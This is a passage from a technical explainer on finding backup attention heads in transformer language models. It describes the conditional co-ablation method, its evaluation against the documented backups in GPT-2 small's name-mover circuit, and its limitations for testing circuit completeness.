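In that circuit, the large interaction is between the name movers and their backups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, which started at 2.57, by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Each loss is slightly smaller than the sum of the losses from removing that group's heads one at a time. Removing all eleven heads lowered the logit difference by 1.30, which leaves an interaction of $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$ between the two groups. Even a researcher who guessed one group exactly and removed all of it would see only a small drop.

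Adding more heads to an ablation can also reduce the damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with values from prompts containing three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell further when they replaced only the circuit's 26 heads.

They also define the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it as the component's noising effect minus its denoising effect. If corrupting a head in a clean run lowers performance by 0.1, and restoring it in a corrupted run raises performance by 0.6, the interaction is −0.5. The interaction is negative for the backup name movers, which makes their noising scores misleadingly low. But denoising scores are near zero for the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, because those heads depend on other heads being active too.

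The choice of prompts affects how much the two rankings differ. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names, it was 0.15. The interaction disappears if the rest of the network responds linearly to the patch. In a benchmark of 129 small transformers with compiled programs, the interaction was zero throughout 99 of them. A search method can therefore do well on much of that benchmark without being able to handle backups.

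*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that in transformers that reverse or sort sequences, some early components had high gradient scores but hardly mattered when ablated individually. Ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted, so the gradient scores may have been more accurate than the single ablations suggested.

### Conditional co-ablation

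Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components whose effects grow after others have gone. It works as follows:

1. Choose a primary set $S$ of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers.
2. Run the intact model on some prompts and save the logits.
3. Ablate each remaining candidate $u$ alone and record the change in all the logits, $\delta_u$.
4. Ablate the whole primary set at once and save the logits as a new reference.
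5. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set and record the change from the new reference, $\delta_{u|S}$.
6. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

The score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u)$$

where $E$ measures the size of a change. On one prompt, with $p_w$ the intact model's probability for token $w$,

$$E(\delta) = \sum_w p_w\,(\delta_w - \bar{\delta})^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_w p_w\,\delta_w$$

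The method averages this over prompts. Raising every logit equally gives a size of zero, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, and ablating a head changes only that logit. A change of 0.1 then has a size of $0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$, and a change of 1.9 has a size of 0.9025. A head whose effect grew from a change of 0.1 to a change of 1.9 would score 0.90.

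The score uses the whole output distribution, so the researcher doesn't need to specify a correct answer. It also captures interactions with groups of any size within the primary set, because the change in a candidate's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, is the sum of all its interactions with one or more primary components. The researcher therefore doesn't need to measure each interaction separately.

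With $n$ candidates, the method takes $2n+1$ runs over the prompts in addition to the clean run, and it doesn't use gradients. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so it takes 283 runs. With 48 prompts on one GPU, this took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers would take 567 runs for GPT-2 small.

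### Does it recover the known backups?

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had documented. The ROC-AUC was 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best gradient-based score from the intact model, AtP\*'s GradDrop, reached 0.665.

Only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, so a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place false positives near the top. Four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top 20. Average precision, which penalises false positives near the top more heavily than ROC-AUC does, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for GradDrop.

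The result depends on removing the right primary set. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output distribution. Starting from those sets gave an ROC-AUC of about 0.40, worse than guessing. The method still reached 0.909 when the candidates came only from layers 9 to 11, where all eight backups are, so it isn't just favouring late layers. Holding normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983.

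The labels behind these figures are somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues write that they chose the eight heads somewhat arbitrarily, keeping those that had no other role in the circuit and whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the total direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 (from 0.57 to 1.68), while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16 (from −0.77 to 0.39). Some of the method's "false positives" may therefore be taking part in the repair.

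### Freezing the heads and completing the circuit

A growing effect suggests that a head helps to repair the loss, but freezing the head's output tests this more directly. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. If those heads had been compensating, preventing their response should lower the logit difference further. It fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups instead.

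A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean a better set of backups. Freezing a head that normally suppresses the right answer, such as head 10.7, also causes a loss, because the head can no longer reduce that suppression. The freezing test alone can't distinguish this effect from a backup taking over.

They next checked whether adding the heads to a circuit made it more complete. They removed the name movers $S$ from both the full model $M$ and a circuit $C$, then compared how far the average logit difference $F$ fell:

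$$D(C) = \Big|\big[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)\big] - \big[F(C) - F(C \setminus S)\big]\Big|$$

This is a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test for one removal, that of the name movers. It ignores any constant gap between the circuit and the model, so it measures only whether both respond the same way to that removal. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' documented circuit.

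In a third test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each selected set and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The last two columns below give the average per-prompt gap in logit difference and the KL divergence between the two outputs.

| Eight heads selected by | Extra loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Gap in logit difference | KL divergence |
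|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Effect after removal, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| GradDrop in the intact model | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 | 1.02 |
| Chance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.47 |

The completeness score can be misleading: the heads in the second row had the lowest incompleteness but carried almost none of the repair. Gong and colleagues describe conditional co-ablation's result in the third test as a close match to the documented backups. The KL divergence supports this, but the gap of 0.99 is large, since removing the name movers and documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30. Random sets were only 0.25 further away.

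### Other ways to rank the candidates

Most of the improvement comes from comparing two states of the model, and other measurements can make the same comparison. Gong and colleagues tested several on the Mary and John task:

| Ranking | ROC-AUC | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 | None |
| Ablation effect after removing the primary set | 0.758 | Primary set |
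| Correlation with the name movers' activity | 0.93 | Primary set |
| Growth in the GradDrop score | 0.938 | Primary set, right and wrong answers |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | Primary set |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 | The name movers' role, position of the right name |
| Growth in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 | Primary set, right and wrong answers |

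The best ranking in this table uses essentially the same comparison that Wang and colleagues used to discover the backups, so it scores well partly because the labels came from that comparison. Its top eight heads also repeatedly included head 10.7, which suppresses the answer. When such a head suppresses the answer less after an ablation, its direct contribution grows, just as a backup's does. Conditional co-ablation should be better at separating suppressors from backups, because a head that only suppresses less has a smaller effect after the ablation and so receives a negative score.

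Gong and colleagues also built a reference set without removing any name movers, to avoid the circular labels. They looked for late heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little directly. They found five, three of which are documented backups. On this set, conditional co-ablation and growth in direct contribution scored almost the same, at 0.983 and 0.985.

These differences are too small to show which method is best. The 95% confidence interval for conditional co-ablation's 0.941 ran from 0.885 to 0.986 because there are only eight backups to find, even though the results varied little between sets of prompts. When a task has a clear right and wrong answer, growth in direct contribution or in GradDrop is a reasonable alternative. Conditional co-ablation is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which outputs the backup affects.

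Correlated activity can identify candidates without ablation. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses it only for that purpose. It groups heads with similar attention activity, predicts what removing the group will do, and compares the actual damage with the damage from removing five matched sets of random heads. The ablation is still needed because two heads can be active together without either being able to replace the other.

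### Evidence from other circuits and models

There are no documented backups outside the Mary and John circuit, so Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much repair was lost when they froze each one, and compared this with the conditional co-ablation ranking on new prompts. They did this for four groups of heads in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), with three sets of prompts for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The method therefore gives some information about repair in these circuits, but it ranks individual heads poorly.

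Conditional co-ablation was also tested on eight models from six families, including Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the four strongest induction heads and ten more selected by conditional co-ablation reduced each model's ability to predict repeated sequences 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

The rival rankings also did well. Averaged over families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for GradDrop in the intact model. In three of the eight models, removing the heads with the largest effects in the intact model did more damage than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation. Any set of important heads would score well on this test, whether or not they are backups, so the result is weak evidence that the method finds backups in newer models.

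### What the search can miss

The researcher has to supply the set of primary components. One name mover was enough to reach an ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. Finding the primary set is hard when two components both carry the signal in the intact model, because ablating one at a time may reveal neither. Measuring direct effects can provide a starting point for components that write straight to the output.

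The main experiments also scored only attention heads. Gong and colleagues tried the method on groups of MLP neurons only to check that it could run on them. MLP layers can contribute to repair, as McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla. Gupta and colleagues included both heads and MLP layers when they measured repair in GPT-2 XL. After they ablated ten heads, the responses of other components, excluding the heads that suppress copied names, supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. The rest came from those heads and from normalisation, so even a complete list of backups would have explained only about half of the repair.

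Backups can also mask each other. If two heads can each replace the name movers, then once the name movers are ablated, ablating just one of the two may still have no effect. This problem seems modest in GPT-2 small. With the name movers ablated, the individual effects of the eight documented backups added up to about 0.82, while removing all eight together had an effect of 1.02. A researcher can look for further backups by adding the heads already found to the primary set and repeating the search. Each repetition takes about half as many runs as the first search because the effects in the intact model don't need to be measured again.

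Removing a whole circuit and searching again can also miss backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* found no strong backup this way, even after removing only the 20 most important parts. But the repeated searches used the same gradient-based method as the first, so they could have missed a backup that only a different measure would detect.

### What a complete circuit must include

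A faithful circuit can leave out a duplicate that also produces the answer. Removing the published circuit from the model shows that a duplicate was missed, because the model still answers correctly.

A published circuit should respond like the full model when researchers remove the same parts from both. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed this test only when a greedy search chose the parts to remove. In those cases, it differed from the full model about as much as a simpler circuit without backups did. Adding the backups made the circuit match the model for the removals that had led to their discovery, but not for removals in general.

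This requirement alone would allow ever larger circuits, so Wang and colleagues also required that every head matter in some situation. For each head $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ changes the circuit's logit difference. Every head in their circuit met this condition, changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. A backup can pass this test even if removing it from the intact circuit has no effect.

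Researchers who claim that a circuit is complete should report which sets of parts they removed, how they chose them, what replacement values they used and how large the remaining gap was. Adding random heads to the circuit is also a useful control, since a larger circuit may match the model better by chance. The removals worth testing depend on what the circuit will be used for. A perfectly dormant backup adds nothing to an explanation of an ordinary run, but a researcher who plans to disable a behaviour by deleting part of the model needs to know what will take over.
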